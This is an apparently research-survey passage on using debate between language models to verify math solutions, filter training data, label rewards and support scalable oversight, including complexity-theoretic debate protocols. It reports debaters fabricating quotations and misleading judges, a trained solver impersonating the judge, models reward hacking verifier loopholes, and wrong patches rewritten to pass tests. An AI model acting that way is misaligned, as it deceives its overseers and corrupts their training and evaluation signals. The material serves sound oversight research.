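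The main measure is the F2 score, which combines precision (P), the share of flagged responses that contain an error, and recall (R), the share of erroneous responses that the system flags. In verification, recall usually means instead the share of correct solutions that the verifier accepts.

F2 = 5PR / (4P + R)

The formula gives recall more weight than precision, on the view that missing an error is worse than raising a false alarm. But about 62% of GPT-4's responses contain an error, so a program that flagged every response would have a recall of 100%, a precision of 62% and an F2 score of about 89. Human experts averaged 89.4. A high F2 score on this test therefore doesn't show that a system can distinguish correct responses from incorrect ones.

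Chen and colleagues ran four of the pairs ten times each on GPT-4's responses. The table gives average F2 scores:

| First debater and judge | Second debater | Better model alone | Competitive | Consensus | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-70B | 81.0 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | GPT-4o-mini | 81.0 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Mistral Small | 81.0 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
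| Llama-3.1-70B | Mistral Small | 77.3 | 60.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

Collaborative debate beat competitive debate by 12 to 37 points but beat consensus by only 0.6 to 2.6. In the first two rows, where the models are about equally capable, collaborative debate beat the better model alone by 2.6 and 2.1 points. With the weaker Mistral Small as a partner, Llama gained 2.5 points and GPT-4o-mini lost 1.5. The protocols therefore differ mostly because competitive prompts do harm, and much less because collaboration helps.

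The worst result came from a single run that paired GPT-4o-mini with DeepSeek-R1. Alone, they scored 82.2 and 74.1. In competitive debate they scored 24.9. For the word problems, it is possible to work back from the published scores to the number of responses flagged:

| System | Errors found (of 87) | Correct responses flagged (of 53) | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 85 | 44 | 89.1 |
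| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 74 | 15 | 84.7 |
| Competitive | 30 | 4 | 39.3 |
| Consensus | 83 | 29 | 90.2 |
| Collaborative | 84 | 32 | 90.5 |

Competitive debate made the judge far too lenient. The judge accepted 57 wrong responses, although each model had caught most of them on its own. Presumably the debater defending the response could usually explain the error away.

The table also shows how much the ranking depends on F2. DeepSeek-R1 alone classified 112 of the 140 responses correctly, while collaborative debate classified 105 correctly. Someone filtering data might still prefer collaborative debate, because 21 of the 24 responses it accepted were correct, compared with 38 of 51 for DeepSeek-R1. Anyone who also wants to keep most of the correct responses would choose DeepSeek-R1.

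For GPT-4o-mini and Llama, collaboration barely distinguished incorrect responses from correct ones on this task. In the single run with GPT-4o-mini as judge, it flagged the responses to 135 of the 140 word problems, including all 87 errors, and cleared only 5 of the 53 correct responses. GPT-4o-mini alone had found 85 errors and cleared 9 correct responses.

Collaborative debate also makes extra model calls, so Chen and colleagues compared it with repeated sampling on a similar budget. A majority vote over 14 samples from either model alone used about 14,700 tokens and scored lower than the debate. A vote that combined samples from both models levelled off at about 82, even with 28 calls. Averaged over ten runs, the debate beat that combined vote by only one to one and a half points.

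The gain also requires two different models. When GPT-4o-mini debated a copy of itself, collaborative debate averaged 80.9, below the 82.2 that a single copy averaged alone, and competitive debate averaged 61.2. Unlike the agents in AEGIS-D, these copies had the same instructions, but the result is another sign that a model gains little from debating itself.

### Fabricated evidence and quote checks

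Competitive debaters in these experiments often misled the judge. Some misstated the requirements of the task. In one debate about a word problem, a debater said the cost of a scooter was unnecessary when it was required. Others made confident claims such as "fundamentally flawed" without adequate support, or drew attention to side issues. An independent rater found the largest share of claims contradicted by the evidence in competitive transcripts, and the largest share supported by it in collaborative ones. The judge's verdicts were also worse after longer competitive debates, which Chen and colleagues attribute to a build-up of uninformative messages.

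Training can make fabrication worse. In one experiment, Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. The critic learned to invent quotations from the solution and to claim falsely that the solver had misread the problem. It put these claims in bold or capital letters, and they often swayed the judge.

A program can catch invented quotations. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) describes a system in which debaters put tags around each quotation from the source text. The program looks for an exact match in the source, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and labels the quotation as verified or unverified for the judge. Chen and colleagues use the same kind of check, with the task and the response as the source.

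This check confirms that the words occur in the source, but not that they support the claim. The theorem agent that misapplied the derivative rule in the minimisation problem could have quoted the problem exactly and still been wrong. Removing punctuation is also risky in mathematics because it makes 1.5 and 15 identical.

For Llama and GPT-4o-mini, removing the quote check barely changed the average F2 of collaborative debate, by about 0.1 points at most. Removing the confidence estimates and the self-criticism as well lowered the score from about 86.2 to 85.6. Consensus-seeking debate with the same pair scored 85.5.

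A correct verdict can also rest on the wrong objection. With Llama and DeepSeek-R1 as debaters, collaborative debate flagged 84 of the 87 faulty word problems. But in the transcripts, the debaters identified only 29% to 58% of the specific errors that human annotators had marked, depending on the type of error. This was at least as good as competitive debate or either model alone, but a person who relied on the explanations would often look for the error in the wrong place.

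### Why an opponent can still help

Collaboration can leave shared mistakes unchallenged, which these scores don't show. A partner that already agrees with a solution has little reason to keep looking for faults, and under the collaborative protocol, two models that agree from the start never debate. An opponent that can win only by discrediting the solution has a reason to examine even the steps that everyone else accepted. Irving and colleagues rely on this incentive in their proposal for overseeing stronger systems.

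The idea is much older than language models. The economists Gentzkow and Kamenica note that people have long used it to justify adversarial courts and a free press. They cite a result from Milgrom and Roberts's *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986) that when parties provide verifiable information, the truth comes out if at least one party wants it known, whatever the truth is. Two debaters on opposite sides of a solution meet this condition, since the critic wants a real error known and the defender wants a valid proof recognised. But they also need the evidence, and the judge has to be able to check it.

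When claims are only partly verifiable, an opponent can both help and harm. Sanesi and Vaccari (2026), in *A Case for Competition in Information Provision*, model biased news sources that face larger penalties for larger lies. A second source with the opposite bias can expose the first, but it also adds its own distortions. In the equilibria they select, the audience benefits if the second source's penalty for lying is high enough. As that penalty rises, the mistakes the second source causes disappear, but it still restrains the first. This suggests that in debate, penalties for false claims matter more than whether the prompt sounds friendly. An "unverified" label penalizes a debater only if the judge counts it against them.

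The best evidence for competition comes from training. When Kenton and colleagues trained a solver without a critic, it learned to fool the judge, for instance by writing comments that impersonated the judge. With a critic in training, the solver didn't come to rely on these tricks, and the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. The critic quibbled over wording but also pointed out steps the solver had skipped.

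*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) shows that training debaters as opponents can be worse for learning than having them cooperate, and that small errors in the verifier's feedback can do disproportionate damage. In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the critic at first won almost every debate by writing at length, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limiting each critique to 50 to 150 words fixed this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error.

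## Using debate to filter data and label rewards

Data filtering uses debate verdicts to decide which solutions go into a dataset. In reinforcement learning, a verdict can serve as a reward label, a score the training algorithm uses to make a model more or less likely to produce similar solutions. Sun and colleagues propose AEGIS-D for both purposes, but their published results cover verdicts on a fixed set of answers, not models trained with those verdicts.

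### From candidates to an accepted pool

The process starts with a set of problems and some candidate solutions to each. The candidates may come from websites, human writers, older competition problems or a language model that attempts each problem several times. A developer can first use a simple program to discard duplicates and unfinished attempts, which takes very little compute. The verifier then examines the remaining candidates one at a time, and those it accepts form the pool. Ideally, an expert audits a sample of the pool before anyone uses it.

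Because the verifier judges each candidate separately, the pool can contain contradictory answers to the same problem, which are easy to detect. Cheng and colleagues' published counts for the AEGIS-D test imply that at least seven of the nine false acceptances across the three debate runs were on problems whose correct answer the system had also accepted. Dropping every problem with two accepted answers would have removed at least those seven wrong answers, along with seven correct ones. But the test included a correct candidate for every problem, and in a pool of very hard problems, a wrong answer will often have no correct answer to contradict it.

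### How precision depends on the starting pool

If a share π of the candidates is correct, and the verifier accepts a share r of the correct ones and a share f of the wrong ones, then:

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

In the AEGIS-D test, debate accepted 63.8% of correct answers and 2.2% of wrong ones, and the single judge accepted 52.3% and 18.0%. The table applies these rates to 1,000 candidates:

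| Correct candidates | Debate: correct / wrong accepted | Debate precision | Single judge: correct / wrong accepted | Single-judge precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 574 / 2 | 99.6% | 471 / 18 | 96.3% |
| 500 | 319 / 11 | 96.7% | 261 / 90 | 74.4% |
| 50 | 32 / 21 | 60.5% | 26 / 171 | 13.3% |
| 10 | 6 / 22 | 22.7% | 5 / 178 | 2.9% |

When most candidate solutions are correct, fairly few of the solutions accepted by even the single judge are wrong. When only 5% of candidates are correct, most of the solutions the single judge accepts are wrong, and so are two in five of those that debate accepts.

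The same calculation is simpler in odds. When a verifier accepts a solution, the odds that it is correct are multiplied by r/f, which is about 29 for debate and 2.9 for the single judge. Reaching 95% precision, or odds of 19 to 1, therefore requires a starting pool in which about 39% of the candidates are correct with debate, compared with about 87% with the single judge.

These estimates rest on very few errors, an average of three per run out of 137 wrong answers. The 95% Wilson confidence interval for this error rate is 0.7% to 6.2%. If 5% of candidates are correct, debate's precision could therefore be anywhere from 35% to 82%, even ignoring the uncertainty in its recall.

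The calculation also assumes that a verifier's error rates stay the same when the pool changes, which is unlikely. A pool with few correct solutions usually contains harder problems, and a stronger model makes more convincing mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of imperfect verifiers, cites a verifier without reference answers that rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong solutions but only 17% of a strong model's. A developer should therefore measure both error rates on a labelled sample from the pool to be filtered.

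### What each error costs

In a benchmark, a false acceptance becomes a wrong answer key. If 15 of 500 problems have wrong keys, a model that answers every problem correctly scores 97%. A one-point difference between two strong models is then hard to interpret, because wrong keys may account for some of it. Cheng and colleagues treat a miss by both of two strong models as a rough sign that a question is flawed. GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school math problems, had 28 such questions out of 1,319, and 10 after a program regenerated the questions with new values. A false rejection only removes a problem, which matters less when replacements are easy to generate.

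If a model learns by imitating the solutions in a training set, a false acceptance gives it a mistake to copy, while a false rejection wastes the computation that produced the solution. A developer can tolerate many false rejections when correct solutions are plentiful. But if only one of a thousand attempts at a problem is correct, rejecting it leaves no example of how to solve that problem.

Reinforcement learning can tolerate more errors than data filtering can, as long as they are random. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) measures a verifier's usefulness by J, the share of correct solutions it accepts minus the share of wrong ones it accepts, which is also the difference between their average rewards. As long as J is above zero, random errors mostly slow training down, because correct solutions still earn more on average. Even a judge whose accepted solutions would be 87% wrong could therefore provide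 a usable training signal. In the AEGIS-D test, J was about 0.62 for debate and 0.34 for the single judge, so debate's labels would train a model roughly 1.8 times as fast per update.

False acceptances tend to do more damage than false rejections, even when J is the same. Gupta and Joshi list a code generation experiment with J = 0.3 in which the final score was 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances. With a perfect verifier, the score was 20.8.

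False rejections can also hinder training. Many training algorithms compare several attempts at the same problem and reinforce those that score above the group's average. If the verifier rejects every attempt, including the correct ones, the scores are all equal and the model learns nothing from that problem.

### The hard solutions that a filter removes

Debate rejected 36% of correct solutions in the AEGIS-D test, and a filter that does this rejects them unevenly across easy and hard problems. Cheng and colleagues found that some of the correct solutions debate rejected were hard ones that the agents struggled to check. Gupta and Joshi report a much clearer pattern for another verifier that doesn't use reference answers, which rejected 0.6% of correct solutions in the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% in the hardest quarter.

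Suppose a pool contains 100 correct solutions to easy problems and 100 to hard ones. At those rates, the filter keeps 99 easy solutions and 51 hard ones, so the hard share falls from 50% to 34%. The imbalance is probably worse in practice, since a model produces fewer correct solutions to hard problems. High precision doesn't rule out this imbalance, because precision doesn't account for the correct solutions the filter rejects. A developer can check for it by using problems with known answers to compare how often the filter accepts correct solutions at each difficulty level.

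Generating more attempts at a hard problem helps only if the verifier's mistakes vary between attempts. If the verifier independently accepts each correct solution with probability 51%, it will accept at least one of four correct solutions 94% of the time. More attempts won't help if it rejects every correct solution because it can't follow the method they share.

Selecting for difficulty also selects mislabelled problems, because a question with a wrong answer key looks hard when every competent model is marked wrong on it. When Cheng and colleagues had a model pick the hardest of up to five rewritten versions of each olympiad problem, 54.0% of its choices passed the first expert audit, compared with 63.5% without this selection. The pass rate was also lower with selection on their other two sources, and the gap was smallest on the source that supplied the most problems (69.0% with selection,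 73.0% without).

### VeRA's answer judge

VeRA's judge has a narrower task than a debate verifier. It only has to tell the answer that a program computed, shown in two of five trials, from the altered answers shown in the other three. The alteration shifts a whole number up or down by some amount and changes a decimal in proportion to its size.

The rule requires four correct verdicts out of five, so a judge cannot pass an item by always giving the same verdict. A judge that always accepts gets two right, and one that always rejects gets three. If the program's answer is wrong, a perfect judge rejects all five times and the item fails. A wrong label therefore gets through only if the judge accepts it at least once.

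Cheng and colleagues compared two thresholds on 50 competition problems with human judgments:

| Rule | False acceptances | False rejections |
|---|---|---|
| At least four of five judgments as expected | 1 | 3 |
| All five as expected | 0 | 14 |

The stricter rule prevented one false acceptance but caused eleven more false rejections. Even an accurate judge would often fail it. If a judge is right on 90% of trials, independently, it gets at least four of five right 92% of the time but all five right only 59% of the time. Cheng and colleagues chose the four-of-five rule because experts would audit the items afterwards. With only 50 items and one false acceptance, the test is too small to estimate reliably how often wrong labels pass.

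The judge also limits how hard the problems can be. When VeRA rewrote Beyond-AIME, a set of difficult competition problems, the judge rejected 44.0% of the candidates whose programs had run correctly. The rewritten olympiad problems that passed were easier than the originals. Sixteen models averaged 44.6% on them, compared with 31.8% on the originals. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the judge is one of three likely causes. The other two are that the original problems were chosen for their difficulty, so rewritten ones would tend to be easier anyway, and that programs can most easily compute answers to problems that can be solved by trying every case.

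### When another kind of check is better

If a program can compute the answer, a developer should usually start with that program. VeRA spent about $11 per problem to write and test programs for recent competition problems. Each new version with different values then required one program run. Experts accepted all 220 versions they audited from the harder sources, although 11 repeated an original problem.

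Changing the structure of a problem is riskier, because there is no known answer to test the new program against. Experts initially accepted 75.4% of these harder problems, and repairs raised that share to 95.1%. A debate verifier could help choose which problems experts should review first. Neither a program nor VeRA's method can supply labels for proofs or most conceptual questions.

Unit tests are another easy source of labels, but they can miss faults. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) presents a way to predict which programming tasks have tests that reward wrong programs, so that a developer can fix or drop those tasks before training. Gupta and Joshi describe an attack that repeatedly rewrote a patch known to be wrong, trying to make it pass the tests. It succeeded on 28.5% of the tasks sampled from a benchmark of real software bugs.

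A formal proof is the strongest check when someone has confirmed that the formal statement matches the original problem. Gupta and Joshi cite a system that automatically translated answers into formal statements before proving them. Its precision was 84.5%, lower than debate's in the AEGIS-D test, though the two tests used different problems. Errors in such a system come from the translation.

Experts are still needed to measure how well any of these methods works. They can audit every item in a benchmark with a few hundred problems. For a training set with a million solutions, checking a random sample of a few hundred is enough to estimate precision, although it won't find most of the individual errors. Experts can also check a separate sample of rejected solutions to estimate how many correct ones the filter is losing.

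### Scale's test on expert data

Scale, a company that sells training data to AI developers, tested whether debate could catch mistakes in answers written by experts. Two models solve a problem separately. If they disagree with each other or with the proposed answer, they debate, and a third model gives the verdict. The baseline was one call to a reasoning model with its maximum thinking budget.

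On the company's most advanced dataset, debate caught 82% of wrong answers, compared with 23% for a single model. It also flagged correct answers more often, by an average of 29 percentage points across the tests. Half of the test answers were wrong, but real data from experts usually contains far fewer errors.

If 90 of 1,000 answers are wrong, debate at these rates would catch about 74 of the wrong answers and flag at least 264 correct ones. These false flags mainly take up a reviewer's time if a person checks them, but a pipeline that deletes the flagged answers loses more than three correct answers for each wrong one it removes.

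When Scale added debate to its production process, just before the last human review, the share of items that the final reviewer flagged fell from 9% to 1%. The company doesn't describe a control group, so other changes to the process could have contributed. Scale also offered live feedback from the debate to the people writing answers. Only 15% engaged with it, but 87% of those who did changed a wrong answer to the correct one.

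Scale has a commercial interest in showing that its data is accurate, and its account omits the baseline's false alarm rate, which is needed to calculate precision. The results suggest that debate can find many errors that a single call misses, but they don't show how much of the improvement a simple vote would have provided.

### Training models on labels from debates

*Debate4MATH* (Zhang and Xiong, 2025) used judged debate to label individual steps of mathematical solutions. One debater argues that a step is correct or useful, and the other argues that it is wrong or unhelpful. After two rounds, a judge picks a winner and gives a confidence score from 0% to 100%. The debaters ran on Qwen2.5-14B and the judge on the smaller Llama-3-8B. This system, called FMAD, labelled 46,290 steps from about 15,000 problems.

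The steps came from the official solutions to the problems, and all three models saw the correct final answer, so FMAD doesn't verify solutions without a reference answer. Nearly all the steps were presumably correct, so a negative label could mean that the judge found a step unhelpful or made a mistake. Zhang and Xiong don't report a human check of the labels.

They then trained a reward model, called MRM, on these labels. It holds its own debate about each step that another model writes and returns a confidence score, which serves as the reward. Training Llama-3-8B this way raised its accuracy on 500 competition problems from 24.0% to 45.1%. The table compares MRM with three other reward models, first as verifiers of the untrained model's answers and then as sources of reward:

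| Reward model | Accuracy as a verifier | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Scores the final outcome | 27.4% | 28.0% |
| Scores each step | 30.6% | 35.4% |
| Math-Shepherd, which labels steps by trying many continuations | 31.9% | 42.9% |
| MRM | 25.8% | 45.1% |

MRM was the weakest verifier, but training with it produced the best model. A reward model can be poor at choosing among finished answers and still give useful feedback on individual steps. The result could also be partly luck, since MRM's lead over Math-Shepherd was 11 problems out of 500, which is within the uncertainty of a single test.

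*DEBATE, TRAIN, EVOLVE* (Srivastava, Bi and colleagues, 2025) uses debate instead of reference answers to label training questions. Three agents debate each question, and the answer they agree on becomes the label. If they don't agree, the label is the majority answer. A single model then trains on the same questions, earning 2 points for matching the label and up to 0.5 points each for correct formatting and brevity.

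Six models improved by an average of 8.9 percentage points on GSM-Plus, a set of altered grade-school mathematics problems. The smallest rose from 42.0% to 55.9%, even though its debates reached the right answer only 53.3% of the time. Every trained model scored higher on this test than the three-agent debate, using only one model call per question. On the original grade-school problems, five models improved and one lost 2.4 points. A second round of debate and training added little, and the smallest model lost 2.8 points on GSM-Plus.

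A model can improve despite so many wrong labels because a wrong label does harm only when the model gives that same wrong answer. If the model's mistakes vary, it is rarely rewarded for them, but if it usually makes the same mistake as the panel, training reinforces that mistake.

Srivastava and colleagues don't compare these labels with ones from a plain vote, so their results don't show that exchanging arguments improved the training. When they trained three models only on questions where the agents had gone through at least one round of critique, the models scored 4.4 points lower on average than when trained on all the questions, including those where the agents had agreed immediately. Having less data probably explains part of this difference.

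*MADA-RL* (2026) and *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) train models to debate better, but they take the reward from known answers.

### Models that learn to exploit the verifier

If the verifier accepts a certain kind of wrong solution during reinforcement learning, training makes the model produce that kind more often. Researchers call this reward hacking when the reward rises while performance on the intended task falls.

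In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) predict which flaw a model will exploit first by multiplying how often the model produces a pattern by how often the judge wrongly accepts it. If a pattern appears in 2% of the 256 responses in a training step and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, it earns about three rewards in that step. They studied responses with no real mathematical content, such as stray symbols and stock phrases, and made these more common by adding them to earlier training data. In all 12 of the main runs where exploitation occurred, the model first exploited the pattern with the highest product.

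A judge's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of whether it would be exploited. Of two related judges, the one that was more accurate on ordinary answers was exploited in all three runs on hard problems, while the other was exploited in only one. Both were exploited even though they had the correct answer to compare with, which a debate verifier would not have.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. The training algorithm reinforces an accepted response more strongly when the other responses in its group fail. If only one response in a group of eight is accepted, it gets a weight of about 2.5; if six are accepted, each gets about 0.5. False acceptances therefore affect training most on hard problems, where most accepted solutions may be wrong.

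Better verifiers reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained with a weak verifier peaked early, while one trained with a stronger verifier kept improving to the end, but a panel of other models disagreed with some of the credit the stronger verifier gave. Verifier errors can also be harmless. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports that errors did no damage when the verifier still ranked responses in the right order, and a language-model judge was one of the harmless cases.

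The AEGIS-D test used a fixed set of answers, so it can't show how reliable debate would be against a model that is learning to pass it. Kenton and colleagues came closest to testing this when they trained a solver and a critic together. With rewards from a judge alone, the solver's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined. With a critic, it peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. With rewards based on known answers, it peaked at 77.3%.

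The stability matters more than the two-point gain because, without known answers, a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked. A method that keeps its accuracy is therefore safer than one that has to be stopped at the right moment.

Training the critic may be essential. In preliminary experiments, a fixed critic worked no better than the judge alone. This is a reason for caution about using a fixed panel such as AEGIS-D as a reward, because the solver can adapt to the panel's weaknesses. But a trained critic can also learn to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues note that this happened in a similar project by Wells and colleagues, where the critic won with spurious objections even as the solver's accuracy rose.

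Training with debate is also slower. Kenton and colleagues used a quarter of the usual learning rate to keep the two players stable, and only half of each batch trained the solver.

### Cost per accepted correct solution

In the AEGIS-D test, the single judge used about 6 model calls for each correct answer it accepted. Debate used between 53 and 132, depending on how many debates ended early. Calls differ in length, so these counts are only a rough guide to the compute used.

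The comparison changes if an expert checks every accepted solution. The table uses the same error rates as before and assumes that the expert makes no mistakes:

| Correct at the start | System | Model calls per correct solution | Expert checks per correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Single judge | 4 | 1.3 |
| 50% | Debate | 31–78 | 1.0 |
| 5% | Single judge | 38 | 7.5 |
| 5% | Debate | 313–784 | 1.7 |

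When 5% of the candidates are correct, debate saves almost six expert checks per correct solution but needs 275 to 745 more calls. It is cheaper if one expert check costs more than about 47 to 127 calls, or roughly $1 to $2.50 at an assumed two cents per call. An expert would charge far more than that to read an olympiad solution. When half of the candidates are correct, debate saves fewer checks, and the break-even price of a check rises to about $1.80 to $4.80.

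A majority vote among five single judges might be more cost-effective than either one judge or a debate. If the judges' errors were independent, the vote would need about 184 calls and 2.5 expert checks per correct solution with the 5% pool. Debate would then be worth its extra calls only if an expert check cost more than about $3 to $14. Repeated judgments by one model usually share errors, so a real vote would probably do worse. A developer can measure this by running both systems on a few hundred labelled candidates before paying to filter the whole pool.

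## Why debate might let a weaker judge oversee a stronger model

Most of the verifiers described so far are about as capable as the models whose work they check. Scalable oversight refers to methods that let a weaker supervisor, such as a person, judge the work of a more capable system. Judged debate might make this possible because a judge who can't check a whole solution may still be able to check one disputed step.

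### Narrowing a dispute to one step

In a hypothetical example, a judge has time to check only one transaction in a ledger of 1,000 that opens at zero. One debater says the closing balance is $52,300, and an opponent says this is wrong. The debater then has to state the balance after transaction 500. The mistake must be in the second half if the opponent accepts that figure, and in the first half if the opponent rejects it.

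They repeat this with the disputed half until one transaction remains. The first exchange leaves 500 transactions in dispute, the second leaves 250, and the tenth leaves only one, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The debater is then claiming, for instance, that the balance was $4,200, the company paid out $300 and the balance became $4,100. The judge only has to subtract to check that claim. A ledger with a million transactions would take 20 exchanges.

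A debater who starts with a false closing balance has to defend a false step, and an honest opponent can trace the error to a single subtraction. An opponent who disputes a correct balance ends up disputing a correct subtraction. The honest side therefore wins in either role, provided that it knows the balance at every midpoint and the judge can subtract.

Arguments in words don't split this neatly, but a dispute about them can still narrow. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One debater writes a large change to a program, and the other claims that one function returns a wrong value. The first traces the function line by line. The second objects to a line that calls a library, the first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the live system runs a different version. A person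 can check which version is running without understanding the rest of the code.

The full argument for a correct answer may branch into thousands of points and replies, while a debate follows a single path through them. Irving and colleagues argue that one path is still good evidence if both debaters are strong, because each has chosen the best arguments available. They compare the judge to a novice who can't evaluate any single move in Go but can count the score at the end of a game.

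### What the complexity result proves

Irving and colleagues made this precise with complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems need. They replaced the human judge with a program, H, that has to run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. The range of questions that H can settle depends on what it gets to see:

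| What the judge sees | Example | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question | Is this list in alphabetical order? | P |
| The question and a proposed solution | Does this completed Sudoku follow the rules? | NP |
| A proposal and one reply | Is there a move that no single reply can beat? | Σ₂P |
| A debate whose length can grow with the question | Who wins a game of Go with a limit on turns? | PSPACE |

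In the third row, the first debater wins if

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

For the debater arguing yes to win, there must be a statement x such that the judge answers yes to the question q whatever reply y the opponent gives. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every" to this condition. With polynomially many rounds, debate can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Researchers widely believe that this class is far larger than NP.

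Counting the primes below a huge number is one of the problems in PSPACE. The debater states the total count and the count for the lower half of the range, and the opponent says which half is miscounted. They repeat this on the disputed half until they disagree about a single number, which takes about 330 exchanges for a 100-digit limit. The judge can then easily check whether that number is prime.

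The debaters' task is hard. To know which half is miscounted, the honest debater needs the true count at every midpoint, and the best method that Irving and colleagues cite would take around 10⁵⁰ steps. The theorem covers optimal play, so it gives both debaters unlimited computation. It makes an equally strong assumption about the judge, since H never makes a mistake and the theorem lets us choose H to suit the problem, which we can't do with a person. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect trainable systems to reach all of PSPACE.

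As with reward hacking, the judge's average accuracy offers limited protection, because a dishonest debater can choose the kind of false step the judge tends to miss.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Debaters with limited computation also face the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters may know that there is a mistake somewhere, but neither can find it. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described the problem in 2020, after it arose spontaneously in debates between people.

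Brown-Cohen and colleagues give an example using prime numbers. Let x be the product of two secret primes, each hundreds of digits long. A standard method, the Miller–Rabin test, quickly shows that x is not prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and no known method finds them in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. The dishonest debater claims that x is prime. To support this, it divides the numbers below x into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor.

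The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false. To win, it has to pick a range that contains a factor, then a smaller range inside it, and so on down to a single number. This amounts to factoring x, and the debater will almost certainly choose wrong at some step. The judge then sees a true claim that a particular number doesn't divide x, so the dishonest debater wins.

A judge who trusted the Miller–Rabin test could settle this, but the example represents cases where a debater has good reason to believe that an argument is wrong but can't turn that reason into steps the judge can check. Letting the honest debater win by saying "there is a mistake here, but I can't find it" doesn't help, because a dishonest debater could say the same about any long, correct argument.

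This reverses the hope behind debate, that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The liar only had to write down ten ranges.

### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by making the debater write out the whole argument. The debate is "doubly efficient" because the honest debater needs only polynomial time and the judge needs far less.

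The simplest version has three steps:

1. One debater writes out every step of the argument.
2. The opponent names one step that it says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step and nothing else.

The ten exchanges in the ledger example become one. The proof also allows cross-examination, in which the judge and the debaters can question separate copies of each debater that haven't seen the rest of the debate. With language models, this only requires removing the earlier messages from the input. A debater that makes up answers as it goes will have trouble keeping them consistent across copies.

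If the judge's answer about each step is fixed and correct, the honest side always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computation. For an argument of T steps, the honest side's work grows roughly as T log T, and the number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is. An obfuscated argument no longer works because the liar can't write it out. In the example about prime numbers, the liar would have to list a failed division for every possible factor, and there are far too many to list.

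The theorem therefore requires an argument that people could check in full, given enough time. A written mathematical proof meets this condition well. The condition excludes cases in which a model reaches a correct conclusion but can't explain its reasoning in a form people can check, which may happen often when the model is much more capable than its judges.

People also disagree about whether a step is acceptable, so the same paper has a version of debate for noisy judges. In one example, a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, a debater excludes a study as clearly flawed and predicts that three quarters of human raters would agree. If the opponent objects, raters look at the study, and the debater wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters. When the argument has to continue from an uncertain judgement, the two debaters jointly generate a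 random number to settle that judgement, so neither can choose the outcome that suits them.

This version also assumes that the conclusion isn't too sensitive to the human judgements. A constant K measures this sensitivity. If K is 1, shifting the probabilities of all the judgements by up to one percentage point shifts the probability of the final answer by at most one point. K can be around 1,000 for a chain of 1,000 judgements that all have to be right. With a 0.1% chance of error at each, at least one will be wrong 63% of the time. Since the number of human judgements debate needs grows with K², having people check every step would take less work in this case.

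A constant number of human judgements can still be large. With the published protocol's numbers, settling one dispute takes about 20 million, even when K is 1. The researchers also checked the theorem in Lean, with different constants.

In older methods from complexity theory, one powerful prover convinces a weak verifier without an opponent. These methods need a task with a precise mathematical definition, and the best-known ones fail when the computation has to consult a black box such as human judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore use two competing provers. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) extends efficient single-prover methods to such computations, so competition may not be necessary.

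### Prover-estimator debate

Writing everything out gives up the main attraction of the original proposal, which was that debaters could focus on a small part of an argument too large to write down. The 2025 protocol restores this ability and deals with obfuscation by changing the opponent's task. One debater, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only has to assign probabilities to the subclaims, rather than find the false one.

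A debate runs as follows:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The prover earns a reward if these new probabilities show that the old one was off in the direction it named, and pays a penalty if they show the opposite.
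5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the process repeats with that subclaim.
6. At the last level, a human judgement replaces the estimator's probabilities.

The primality example shows why obfuscation no longer helps the prover. In a simplified version, exactly one of the ten subclaims is false and neither side knows which. The estimator assigns probability 0 to x being prime, probability 1 to exactly one subclaim being false, and therefore 90% to each subclaim being true. These probabilities are consistent, so the prover gains nothing from the split. The prover then picks a subclaim and argues that 90% is too low. It gains 0.1 if the subclaim is true, which happens nine times out of ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false, so it gains nothing on average unless it knows where the flaw is.

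The proof shows that for any prover, there is an estimator whose probabilities the prover can't profitably dispute, and that this estimator needs only a limited multiple of the prover's computation. The multiple can be large because it includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims in each split. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The multiple is an upper bound, and a trained estimator might need much less computation.

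An honest prover now has a harder task, because a dishonest estimator can set every probability slightly too low. Suppose a conclusion requires ten subclaims, all of which are true. The estimator again gives each a probability of 90% and claims that exactly one is false, which gives the conclusion a probability of zero. The conclusion's probability is then off by 100 percentage points, although each subclaim's is off by only ten.

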